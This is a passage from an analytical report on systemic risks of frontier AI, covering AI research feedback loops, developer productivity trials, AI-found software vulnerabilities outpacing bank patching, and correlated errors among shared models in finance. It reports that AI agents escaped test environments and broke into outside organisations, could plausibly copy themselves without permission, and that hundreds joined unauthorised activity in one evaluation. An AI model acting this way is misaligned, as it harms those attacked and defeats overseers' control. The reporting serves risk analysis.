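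Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated $\sigma$ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from how the ratio of computing power to staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. They got 2.58, which means that researchers can readily replace chips. When they accounted for larger frontier models needing larger experiments, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative $\sigma$ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a $\sigma$ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

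Both results come from the same 27 annual observations. Whitfill and Wu had no better data, so they relied on one report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company's research computing was a third of its training computing in every year. They warn that this assumption could badly distort the second result because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance. The data can't establish which side is right.

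Those who expect the loop to continue reply that better researchers need fewer experiments, because they can choose them more carefully and can test ideas on small models and extrapolate. Forethought's report on automated research accepts that limited computing power and months-long training runs would slow the loop, but finds plausible workarounds for both. Cunningham and colleagues, however, cite evidence that past improvements in algorithms helped mainly at large scale, so better algorithms might help little without more chips. They also note a weakness in this argument: companies looked for methods that work at large scale because they were scaling up, and might look for different ones if their supply of chips were fixed.

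A METR experiment described by Cunningham and colleagues gives some direct evidence on diminishing returns. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that human volunteers also compete to train faster. Human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' first gains were cheap, but their progress roughly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. This is the pattern to expect if AI quickly exhausts the easy ideas, though the agents' results come from a single run on one task.

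### Randomised trials and surveys of developers

METR ran a trial of AI's effect on programmers between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers thought AI had made them faster, and their estimates were off by about 40 percentage points on average.

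In August 2025, METR (2026) started a follow-up trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut completion times by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for new developers, though both confidence intervals include zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimates an overall gain of 6%, with gains of between 5% and 25% depending on the developer and the task.

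These figures probably understate the gains, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people willing to be in the control group, so METR is now redesigning the study.

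Surveys produce larger estimates. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but increasing the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question's wording. Speed can rise more than value because people take on tasks that are now quick but not very important, such as building an interactive dashboard they gain little from.

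Even the figures for value may be too high. METR's staff, who know that participants' beliefs differed from the measured results in the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could inspect public work from two of them and found that both had overstated their gains.

### What the laboratories report

Most of these people don't work at frontier laboratories, which have newer models and far more computing power. The most detailed inside account is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. In May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures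 the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI had multiplied their output by about four. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was preparing to go public when it released these figures, so the company had some reason to present its models favourably.

AI models have improved quickly on research benchmarks with clear goals. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 achieved roughly a threefold speed-up, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible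 result, while two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. But the agents' result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

Anthropic also tested research judgment by asking models to propose the next step at 129 moments when a researcher had made a bad choice. Another Claude model, which could see how each session had ended, preferred the AI's proposal to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview. Because the test included only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, it doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. The increase between models is more informative, provided that the judging model doesn't favour newer models.

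### Why a speed-up is not the ratio

These measurements show how much AI helps with particular tasks or with people's work. None of them gives $\lambda/\beta$, which describes how much software improves in return for research effort. A fourfold gain in coding also speeds up research less than fourfold. If coding takes half of a project's time and becomes four times as fast, the whole project becomes only 1.6 times as fast.

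Cunningham and colleagues multiply three terms: $\lambda/\beta$, how much research effort rises when AI capability rises, and how much capability rises when software improves. Progress accelerates by itself if the product exceeds 1. With $\lambda/\beta$ at about 1 and capability measured on Epoch AI's index, each additional index point must raise research productivity by at least 15% to meet this condition.

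Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when trials had found no clear productivity gain from AI. If AI now multiplies productivity by four, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain is about 9% per point. At 15% per point, researchers would now be more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining, though they think it is getting stronger.

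This conclusion depends heavily on the first term. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold. If the tenfold estimate is right and everything else is unchanged, the threshold drops to about 7% per point, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. Other corrections would weaken the loop. The fourfold gain is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4% per point. Research effort may also have grown much faster than they assume, which would lower $\lambda/\beta$. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

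Companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and computing power, which would measure $\sigma$ directly but would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

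### Narrow and broad acceleration

Even a self-sustaining loop might speed up only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the wider economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could become extremely good at tasks whose results can be checked quickly and reliably, such as programming and much of mathematics, while improving slowly at work that is harder to judge.

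Acceleration can also be temporary if AI speeds up only some parts of its development. If training depends on two processes and AI can speed up only one of them, the other soon takes up nearly all the time. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI can help with the next bottleneck.

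A broad acceleration would strain the whole economy. Workers and firms would have less time to adapt, and Cunningham and colleagues think the costs of such a transition may rise with its speed. Some economists argue that this happened when Chinese imports displaced American manufacturing jobs. Regulators, courts and legislatures would fall further behind, and political leaders might use a temporary gain in power to capture the institutions meant to restrain them. These are arguments rather than measurements. Political resistance could also slow the acceleration. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

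Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. It would be uneven, and it could harm a system long before it showed up in economic growth. It would probably speed up the search for software flaws, because an attacker can check immediately whether an exploit works. Repairs would still take longer, because people have to test them and install them on every affected machine.

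## Software vulnerabilities found faster than they can be fixed

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to steal data, take control of a system or stop it working. Frontier models have become very good at finding these flaws, and during 2026 they began to find them faster than many organisations could check, repair and test them. This is the best-measured channel from AI capability to systemic harm, at least in its early steps. Researchers can count the flaws and some of the repairs, but they know much less about the damage.

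### How a backlog grows

A company's backlog consists of the flaws that someone has found and nobody has yet repaired. Let $B_t$ be the backlog at the start of month $t$, $D_t$ the number of flaws discovered that month, and $C_t$ the number the company can repair. Then

$$B_{t+1}=\max(0,\;B_t+D_t-C_t)$$

so the backlog grows whenever discoveries exceed the capacity for repair.

Suppose a company has no backlog and can repair 100 flaws a month. At 80 discoveries a month, it keeps up. If AI doubles discoveries to 160, the backlog grows by 60 a month and reaches 720 after a year. A new flaw at the back of the queue would then wait more than seven months for repair. British regulators quoted in Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) say attackers with advanced AI may need only hours or days to exploit a flaw, down from weeks or months.

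Even if the surge ended after that year and discoveries fell back to 80 a month, the company could fix only 20 more vulnerabilities a month than it found, so it would need three years to clear the backlog of 720.

The model gives all flaws equal weight, so it overstates the risk if the company repairs the dangerous ones first. If one flaw in twenty is serious, only eight of the 160 found each month are serious, and the queue could consist almost entirely of minor flaws. But someone has to examine all 160 to find those eight, and a flaw that looks minor on its own can matter in combination with others.

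Capacity also depends on much more than writing the repair. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, lists the steps. Staff must rule out false alarms, judge how much each flaw matters, work out which systems and services it affects, and assign it to the right team. Then they must write a fix, test it and install it safely on live systems. The slowest step limits how many flaws a company can fix. If it can write 300 repairs a month but test only 100, a tool that doubles the speed of writing them won't raise its capacity.

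### Why hurried repairs cause outages

A repair can break working software, so staff normally test it first against the other programs that depend on that software. When the backlog of repairs grows, they are under pressure to test less.

Suppose 1% of repairs cause an outage. If the company installs 100 repairs a month, it should expect about one such outage a month. If it cuts testing to install 160 a month and the failure rate doubles to 2%, it should expect 3.2, more than three times as many. These failure rates are invented, but they show how a company can keep its backlog at zero and still become less reliable.

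The Bank of England considers the volume of software patches a possible source of systemic risk in itself, even if AI never enables reliable attacks on well-defended targets. In every scenario it considers, it expects banks to have to patch much more often and faster, and to make more errors as a result. Delaying patches leaves an organisation exposed to attack, but rushing them could cause an outage like the one the faulty CrowdStrike update caused in 2024.

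### What the 2026 figures show

According to the Bank of England's July report, Anthropic had used one model, Claude Mythos Preview, to identify 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software by 22 May 2026. It had disclosed 1,596 of them, about 7%, to the maintainers of 281 projects. Some candidates will turn out to be false alarms or duplicates, so the other 21,423 can't all be counted as confirmed flaws, and those disclosed have not necessarily been fixed. Still, the small share disclosed fits the view that discovery is no longer the slow step.

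Figures from two software makers come closer to measuring repairs. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported fixing 423 bugs in a single month, around 20 times its normal rate. The security company Palo Alto Networks normally lists fewer than five publicly recorded vulnerabilities a month in its products. Its May update listed 26, and AI models scanning its code had found most of them.

Mozilla's figure is the best evidence against a fixed repair capacity, since $C$ evidently rose along with $D$. But Mozilla was repairing its own code. A bank runs software from many suppliers and has to test and install each repair they publish, so customers' queues get longer when suppliers work faster. Neither company's figures show how long customers took to install the repairs, which determines how long they stay exposed.

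AISI, the British government's testing body, tests what AI models can do in a cyberattack. In 2026 the latest models completed both of its harder simulations, each of which required a long sequence of steps against a small company network. No earlier model had finished either one. Two years before, frontier models could complete only short, self-contained cyber tasks. In a separate exercise, GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to work out how a finished program functions, compared with about 12 hours for a human expert.

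The simulated networks had no active defenders watching for intruders or trying to shut them out, so the tests don't show that a model could carry out a reliable, undetected attack on a well-defended bank. The Bank of England cites separate evidence of such limits from METR, which judged in May that AI agents inside the leading laboratories could plausibly start running copies of themselves without permission but could not do so robustly. But AISI has given reasons why its tests may understate what the models can do at their best.

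The absence of defenders has since become somewhat less reassuring. *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that AI agents escaped from developers' test environments and broke into real outside organisations, including the AI platform Hugging Face. A handful of break-ins doesn't establish how often such attempts would succeed, or whether the agents could have stayed hidden from a bank's security staff.

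### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

According to the Bank of England, whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI depends on how much further the technology improves, how quickly malicious users get hold of it, and how quickly firms speed up their repairs.

Further improvement in AI models could help attackers or defenders. Current models are better at finding flaws than at doing all the work needed to repair them safely, which favours attackers. An attacker also needs only one overlooked flaw. If a firm has a 99% chance of repairing each flaw in time, and the chances are independent, it has a 45% chance of repairing all of 80 flaws and only a 20% chance of repairing all of 160. However, an unrepaired flaw doesn't guarantee a successful attack, because access controls, divided networks and monitoring can still stop an intruder.

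For now, developers hold back malicious users by restricting their most capable models to trusted customers or releasing them with safeguards. Heavy use is also expensive. But safeguards can fail, criminals can take over a trusted customer's account, and prices have been falling. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, are the bigger problem in the medium term. The Bank cites evidence that they trail the best closed models by only four to eight months and that users can often remove their safeguards easily. Open-weight models are also cheaper to run, so they could become dangerous before they fully catch up.

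The lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders a head start, but how much it helps depends on how fast they can repair flaws. Suppose a new closed model can find 1,000 existing flaws in a firm's systems, and the firm can repair 100 a month. If an open-weight model with the same ability appears after four months, 600 flaws remain for attackers to find. If it appears after eight months, 200 remain. A firm that could repair 250 a month would have finished after four months. Delaying the spread of a capability therefore does little for a firm that doesn't repair its flaws in the meantime.

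The backlog model understates the case for defenders. They can search their own code before releasing it, they often get the best models first, and attackers cannot use a flaw once everyone has fixed it. Old code also contains a limited number of flaws. On this view, 2026 looks like a painful clean-up that should leave software safer, and a record month like Mozilla's is what one would expect. Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) called the balance between attack and defence uncertain and found no evidence of an immediate systemic threat. It warned against alarmist readings and noted that the claims about Mythos then rested on Anthropic's own announcements, which might partly serve as marketing. AISI's later tests have removed some of the doubt about those claims.

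The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) concluded in a warning issued on 7 July 2026 that frontier AI gives attackers an advantage in the short to medium term, because they can find flaws and carry out attacks faster and on a larger scale. Fixing existing flaws helps only where people install the patches, and new code brings new flaws. The Bank of England advises firms to plan for a lasting rise in the number of vulnerabilities rather than a passing surge.

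Much of this disagreement is about timing, and some is about whose software is being considered. A browser maker that has its own engineers and can send updates directly to its users is probably gaining on attackers already. A small lender has fewer specialists and depends on its suppliers for fixes. Any firm that runs a system its supplier no longer supports may get no fix at all, however quickly its own staff work. A single judgement about whether attackers or defenders are ahead would average over these cases, although attackers can choose to target the weakest firms.

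### The Bank of England's three scenarios

The Bank of England combined the three factors into indicative scenarios for the financial system. It does not treat the scenarios as forecasts.

In the best case, AI's offensive abilities don't rapidly grow or spread to malicious users, and defenders adapt quickly enough to keep the backlog of unfixed vulnerabilities broadly stable. Firms still face constant patching, occasional outages from faulty patches, and a lasting expense that leaves less money for other investment. They may also come to depend on a handful of AI companies to find and fix flaws in their software. Attacks elsewhere in the economy can still leave some borrowers short of cash, but the effect on banks remains limited.

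In the middle scenario, AI improves further but still can't attack well-defended targets reliably and at scale without human help. Large banks and major suppliers keep up with fixing vulnerabilities. The risk comes from smaller suppliers, widely used software components, and sectors that finance depends on, such as energy and telecoms. If a supplier is attacked, or shuts down a service as a precaution, it could disrupt several banks at once. Measuring the backlog of unfixed vulnerabilities at large banks would give little warning, because it may not rise much.

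In the worst case, AI improves and spreads rapidly while adaptation is slow, and the number of known, unfixed flaws rises sharply, including in software that much of the sector uses. Attackers could then exploit similar flaws at several firms at the same time, or firms might install untested fixes in an emergency. Suppliers might be unable to help all their customers at once. Disruption could reach payments, trading and settlement, and if nobody could judge its extent, people might lose confidence in firms that were still sound. This loss of confidence resembles the reassessment shock that Kaufman and Scott described in banking.

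Later evidence on improvement, spread and adaptation makes the best case harder to rely on. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that frontier capabilities had continued to grow since July, notably in AI agents and open-weight models, and that cyber and operational risks had become a more prominent threat to financial stability. On adaptation, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the European Central Bank (ECB) found deficiencies at 92% of the lenders in its latest annual review, and that nearly three-quarters received poor scores. The review covers security and information technology generally, so the 92% figure doesn't measure how many banks are losing ground to AI, but it suggests that many started from a weak position.

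### What supervisors have asked for

In a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors dated 28 August 2026, Andrew Bailey warned that frontier AI may materially alter "the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk". Bailey is governor of the Bank of England and chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an advisory body that monitors the global financial system. The change could undermine confidence across that system, especially because many firms rely on a few outside suppliers. Muncaster reports that Bailey urged firms to prepare for faster patching and for disruption at several firms at once. He also stressed the ability to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning on machines wiped of all existing software.

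Bailey's letter also asked authorities to support the safe and responsible release of AI models worldwide, according to the FSB (2026). This request could matter as much as the advice to banks, since the date and terms of a release affect how long defenders have before others get the same abilities.

The FSB can't compel banks to act. The most concrete demand from a supervisor came before the FSB's letter, on 7 July, when Claudia Buch, chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executives of the euro area's significant banks. In that letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), she warned that new models were shortening the time between a flaw being found and being exploited. The ECB wanted existing weaknesses repaired quickly and expected each bank to submit an action plan by 31 October, according to a notice from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA,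 *ECB urges banks to draw up action plans addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026). Pape (2026), in *ECB tells banks*, adds that the order covers the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley. In early August the EU's three financial supervisory authorities jointly called for stronger governance and more consistent supervision, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026).

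British authorities have relied more on guidance. In May the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury suggested that firms consider automated and AI-enabled defences that can match the speed of AI-driven attacks. By October the FCA was warning that firms' existing controls could not keep up (Hodge, 2026, *FCA warns AI may reveal more cyber vulnerabilities firms can cope with*). On 19 November the regulators published non-binding practices. Financial News reports that the regulators want firms to look for weaknesses continuously instead of at intervals, starting with external-facing systems. They encourage automatic patching where feasible, especially where it doesn't interrupt service.

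Automatic patching speeds up the slowest steps, but it can also remove the pause in which someone might notice a faulty patch. The regulators are similarly cautious about AI tools for finding flaws, because these tools can give different answers when they repeat the same assessment. Firms therefore need to validate the results.

The Bank of England will include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 stress test of the financial sector's ability to withstand cyber incidents and restore services, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). It also scheduled an exercise in December 2026 for financial authorities to practise coordinating their response to several AI-related incidents at once. These exercises can show whether firms would recover in time, but if models continue to be released at the present pace, several more generations will be out before the stress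 test's first results. Clancy (2026), in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, reported on 3 December that European authorities were facing calls for "quick and dirty" answers, and for action on poor patching by big technology companies, which banks rely on to repair the software they supply.

### Incidents and losses

Incident counts are the nearest thing to data on harm. Financial firms reported more cyber incidents to the FCA in October 2026 than in all but one month of the previous five years. The total was 52% above the previous 18-month peak, set in May 2025, according to Financial News.

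This count doesn't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't, or serious incidents from trivial ones. Firms may also be noticing and reporting more. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 64% of respondents named vulnerability management and patching as the area where awareness of frontier AI had raised management attention most, and 88% expected AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years. There appears to be no public estimate of how much money firms have lost through flaws that AI discovered, or of how many successful attacks used a flaw that was already in someone's backlog.

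Large losses at one firm would not necessarily be a systemic event. Banco de España cites research linking cyberattacks to deposit withdrawals, and finds that an attack on a bank's technology supplier can disrupt payments and leave banks short of cash. It argues that attacks would threaten the whole system only if they were simultaneous, severe and prolonged, and hit many banks or a supplier that many of them use.

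## Many users of few models and correlated failure

If a hundred banks each build their own model to assess borrowers, the models make different mistakes. One bank lends too much to restaurants, another lends too little, and much of this cancels out across the banking system. If all hundred rely on the same AI model and it underestimates the risk of restaurant loans, they all make too many of them at once, and the error becomes a common shock.

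Farmers who all plant one variety of crop run a similar risk, because a single disease can destroy the whole harvest. Security researchers borrowed the farming term "monoculture" to describe computers that all run the same software. The argument about shared decision-making algorithms goes back to *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), which showed that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

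### The risk floor

Suppose $N$ AI agents each make an error $e$ with an average of zero and a variance of $\sigma^2$. Let $\rho$ be the average correlation between the errors of two agents, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. To find the variance of the average error, add up all the variances and covariances and divide by $N^2$. There are $N$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $N(N-1)$ covariances that average $\rho\sigma^2$, so

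$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{N\sigma^2+N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2}{N^2}=\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N}+\rho\sigma^2$$

The first term shrinks towards zero as the number of agents, $N$, grows. The second term doesn't depend on $N$, so it is the risk floor. If $\rho$ is 0.25, the floor is a quarter of one agent's variance, and a million agents reduce the risk no further than four independent ones would.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, estimated the floor for AI models acting as traders, which is the variance that remains however many agents are averaged. One model had a variance of 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, so the correlation between agents, $\rho$, is a little under one half. The average of eight such agents has a variance of 0.011/8 + 0.010, or 0.0114, compared with 0.021/8, or 0.0026, for eight independent agents. Adding thousands more of these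 traders would reduce the variance only to about 0.010, roughly the same as for two independent ones.

Variance is a poor guide to rare disasters. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) instead derives a lower bound on losses in the worst cases. Suppose a shared model has a 1% chance each year of a failure that costs every user $100. The expected annual loss is $1 per user, but the average loss in the worst 5% of years is $20 per user, however many users there are. If many users faced the same risk independently, the average loss per user would stay close to $1 even in bad years.

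### How similar the traders were

To estimate the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers from each model to each scenario, then removed the part of the trade that the price gap explained, because agreement on that part does no harm. If an asset worth $120 is selling for $100, for example, traders should agree to buy it. The researchers then calculated how closely the remaining parts of the trades matched for all 21 pairs of models.

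More capable models matched each other more closely, whether capability was measured by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, or by ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. Whether two models came from the same company made no statistically significant difference. If that is right, a firm that adds a second supplier gets less protection than it might expect.

The evidence for this is thin, however. Each of the seven models appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model can affect many of the results, and standard significance tests will overstate the certainty. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies. Any seven of them include only three same-company pairs, which is far too few to detect a modest effect.

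The result also doesn't necessarily mean that risk rises, for two reasons. First, matching trades aren't necessarily errors, as Ross and colleagues acknowledge, since two models may both sell based on the same sound analysis. Second, a higher correlation raises the floor only if the variance doesn't fall enough to offset it. If $\rho$ rose from 0.3 to 0.5 while better reasoning halved $\sigma^2$, the floor would drop by a sixth. The paper reports how correlation changes with capability but not how variance does.

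### Simulated markets with true and false information

The same researchers then simulated a market for a single asset. AI traders, all running the same model, traded alongside others who bought and sold at random. Over 100 rounds, the asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The tracking error is the average distance between the price and the true value.

With accurate information, the market worked better when it had more AI traders. In markets with no random traders, the tracking error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three but traded the most cautiously, so it corrected wrong prices more slowly. Similar behaviour helped here because all the traders were pushing the price in the right direction.

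In the next experiment, every AI trader received eight comments each round, all claiming that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high. The market's tracking error grew with the number of AI traders, and with only AI traders it reached five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. When the comments were mixed and generic, all the models' trades moved the price in the right direction. With the false comments, only 68% of Gemini's trades, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did.

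This experiment is a strong demonstration that a shared source of information can turn a stabilising group of traders into a destabilising one, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of shared models. The comments would have misled any trader who believed them, and since each market contained only one AI model, the experiment can't show whether a mix of models would have resisted them better. It also doesn't show that AI is easier to fool than people, because no people took part and the random traders didn't read the comments.

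Ross and colleagues ran each version of the false-information test only three times, and the accurate-information test five times. The AI traders also started with identical portfolios, so they ran out of cash or shares at similar times, which made them behave more alike than real traders would. Real traders can learn that a source is unreliable, and real markets contain many connected assets. These differences could make the effect weaker or stronger.

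### Shared errors outside trading

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied far more models, though on exam questions rather than trades. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests, one with 349 models and the other with 71. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, versus 13% by chance, and 60% of the time on the second, versus 33% by chance.

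More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after accounting for which company made them, which supports the trading result. But models from the same company also agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on one leaderboard and 2.2 on the other. In a third dataset, where 20 models rated how well CVs fitted jobs, the company effect wasn't statistically clear. A comparison of three same-company pairs could easily miss an effect of this size, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Switching to a model from another company probably reduces shared errors a little.

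Some of the agreement may come from the test itself. The best models fail mainly on hard questions, which may have one especially plausible wrong answer. If the answer key is wrong, the best models will appear to share an error when they all answer correctly.

A similar problem affects *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. It defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, so if two good forecasters both give an event a 60% chance and it doesn't happen, they have identical errors through bad luck alone. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training. These correlations therefore can't be used directly in the risk-floor formula as a measure of shared flaws.

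Shared errors also weaken the common safeguard of having one AI model check another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A bank that checks its lending model with a second model could miss the errors the two models share, which are the ones that matter most for the financial system.

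### Monoculture without a shock

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or a shared algorithm that ranks candidates more accurately. The firms choose in a random order. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the next person on the same list, and nothing corrects the mistake if the algorithm has overrated that person. An independent evaluator would have reassessed the remaining candidates.

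"Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" proves that, under fairly mild conditions, there is always an algorithm more accurate than human evaluators that each of two competing firms would choose regardless of its rival's choice, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it. The harm can disappear if the algorithm improves enough, since a perfect ranking would give the two firms the two best candidates.

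The harm may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how much a hiring market can lose from monoculture and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in markets that fit its model. It doesn't establish how large the loss would be in other models.

Kim and colleagues used real CVs and job descriptions to simulate firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used AI models picked at random, about 20% got none, although some of those were no doubt poor candidates. In a related simulation, the firms hired the best people when they used the latest model from each AI company, even though those models were more alike than a random selection. Accuracy helped more than variety, so a regulator who pushed firms towards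 less accurate models for the sake of variety could make their hiring decisions worse.

### Whether AI traders follow the crowd

Traders can also move together through herding, which is when they ignore their own information and copy each other. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper, repeated a 2009 experiment, replacing the 32 financial professionals with four AI models. In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader sees the earlier trades and a private signal of the asset's value that is right 70% of the time, then buys, sells or does nothing.

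The AI models based between 61% and 97% of their decisions on their own signal, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. They disregarded that signal because of the trading history in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people, and when they did, they traded against the crowd. On this evidence, AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles.

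However, the models' independence was partly a mistake. In nearly two thirds of cases, they worked out the asset's value from their own signal alone and ignored the information in earlier trades. After Hansen and Lee told the models when following the crowd would be profitable, the models followed it in 47% of decisions in one version of the experiment. A bank would tune its trading models for profit, so this version may be closer to how models will behave in real markets.

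Hansen and Lee also say that model monoculture was not their focus. Each trader in their study received a separate signal, so traders who reasoned identically could still make different trades. When traders all read the same news, identical reasoning leads them to make the same trades, even if none of them copies another.

In one variation, red marked the good signal and green the bad one, the reverse of their usual meanings. Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, selling on good news and buying on bad, while the newer Claude 3.7 behaved normally. A market where every trader used Claude 3.5 would have failed completely, even though no trader was herding.

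Other simulations give conflicting results about bubbles. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), AI traders kept prices close to the asset's true value, but their strategies varied less than people's. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI traders shared human habits, such as expecting recent price movements to continue, and that prompts could easily change their behaviour. *Machine Spirits* (2026) concluded that bubbles are hard to predict in a market with AI traders. An assessor would do better to test the models and prompts that firms use than to rely on general findings about AI traders.

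### Different models that react to each other

Even a group of agents that share no model can have a risk floor. Nagaraj and Lee consider agents that each cause some harm of their own, $\mu$ on average, and add a fraction $\lambda$ of the average harm caused by the others. The group average is then $\mu/(1-\lambda)$. If $\mu$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.2 in calm conditions, the average is 1.25. If agents defer to each other more under stress and $\lambda$ rises to 0.6, the average doubles to 2.5. The increase affects the whole group at once, even if the agents' own errors are independent.

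Buying from more suppliers doesn't remove this kind of risk, but dividing the agents into separate groups can, if the groups don't respond to each other and don't all come under stress at the same time. This result is a theorem about an assumed form of interaction, and the paper describes fitting its models to real data as the central open problem. A single failure can also spread through dense connections between agents, and analyzing that spread requires a different kind of calculation.

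In August 2026 METR reported that hundreds of agents in a single evaluation had joined the same unauthorised activity. If 1,000 agents each had an independent 1% chance of joining, even 40 of them doing so would be extraordinarily rare. A shared model, contact between the agents or both could explain such a large group. An estimate that treated the agents as independent would have been badly wrong in any of these cases.

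### Measuring shared dependence

Error correlation is hard to observe, so assessors usually start by looking at who supplies the models. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms run jointly with the FCA, asked each firm to name its top three outside suppliers of models. Three companies accounted for 44% of the names given, up from 18% in 2022. The figure for cloud computing was 73%.

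The 44% is a share of mentions, although people often quote it as the three companies' share of the market for third-party models. A supplier whose model decides on loans counts the same as one whose model summarises meetings. Outside suppliers provided only a third of the AI applications that firms reported. The figures are now two years old, and the Bank of England, in its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, promised a new edition of the survey in 2026.

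The Herfindahl index, $H$, is the sum of the squares of each supplier's share, and it describes concentration more fully than the top-three share does. With shares of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, the index is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01, or 0.42. Four equal suppliers give 0.25, and a single supplier gives 1. A top-three share of 44% is compatible with any index from about 0.06 to 0.19, so it can't distinguish one dominant supplier from three of equal size.

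The index is also the chance that two users picked at random have the same supplier, which connects it to the risk floor. Let $\rho_s$ be the correlation between two users of the same model and $\rho_d$ the correlation between users of different models. If each supplier offers one model and there are many users, the average correlation is

$$\rho=H\rho_s+(1-H)\rho_d$$

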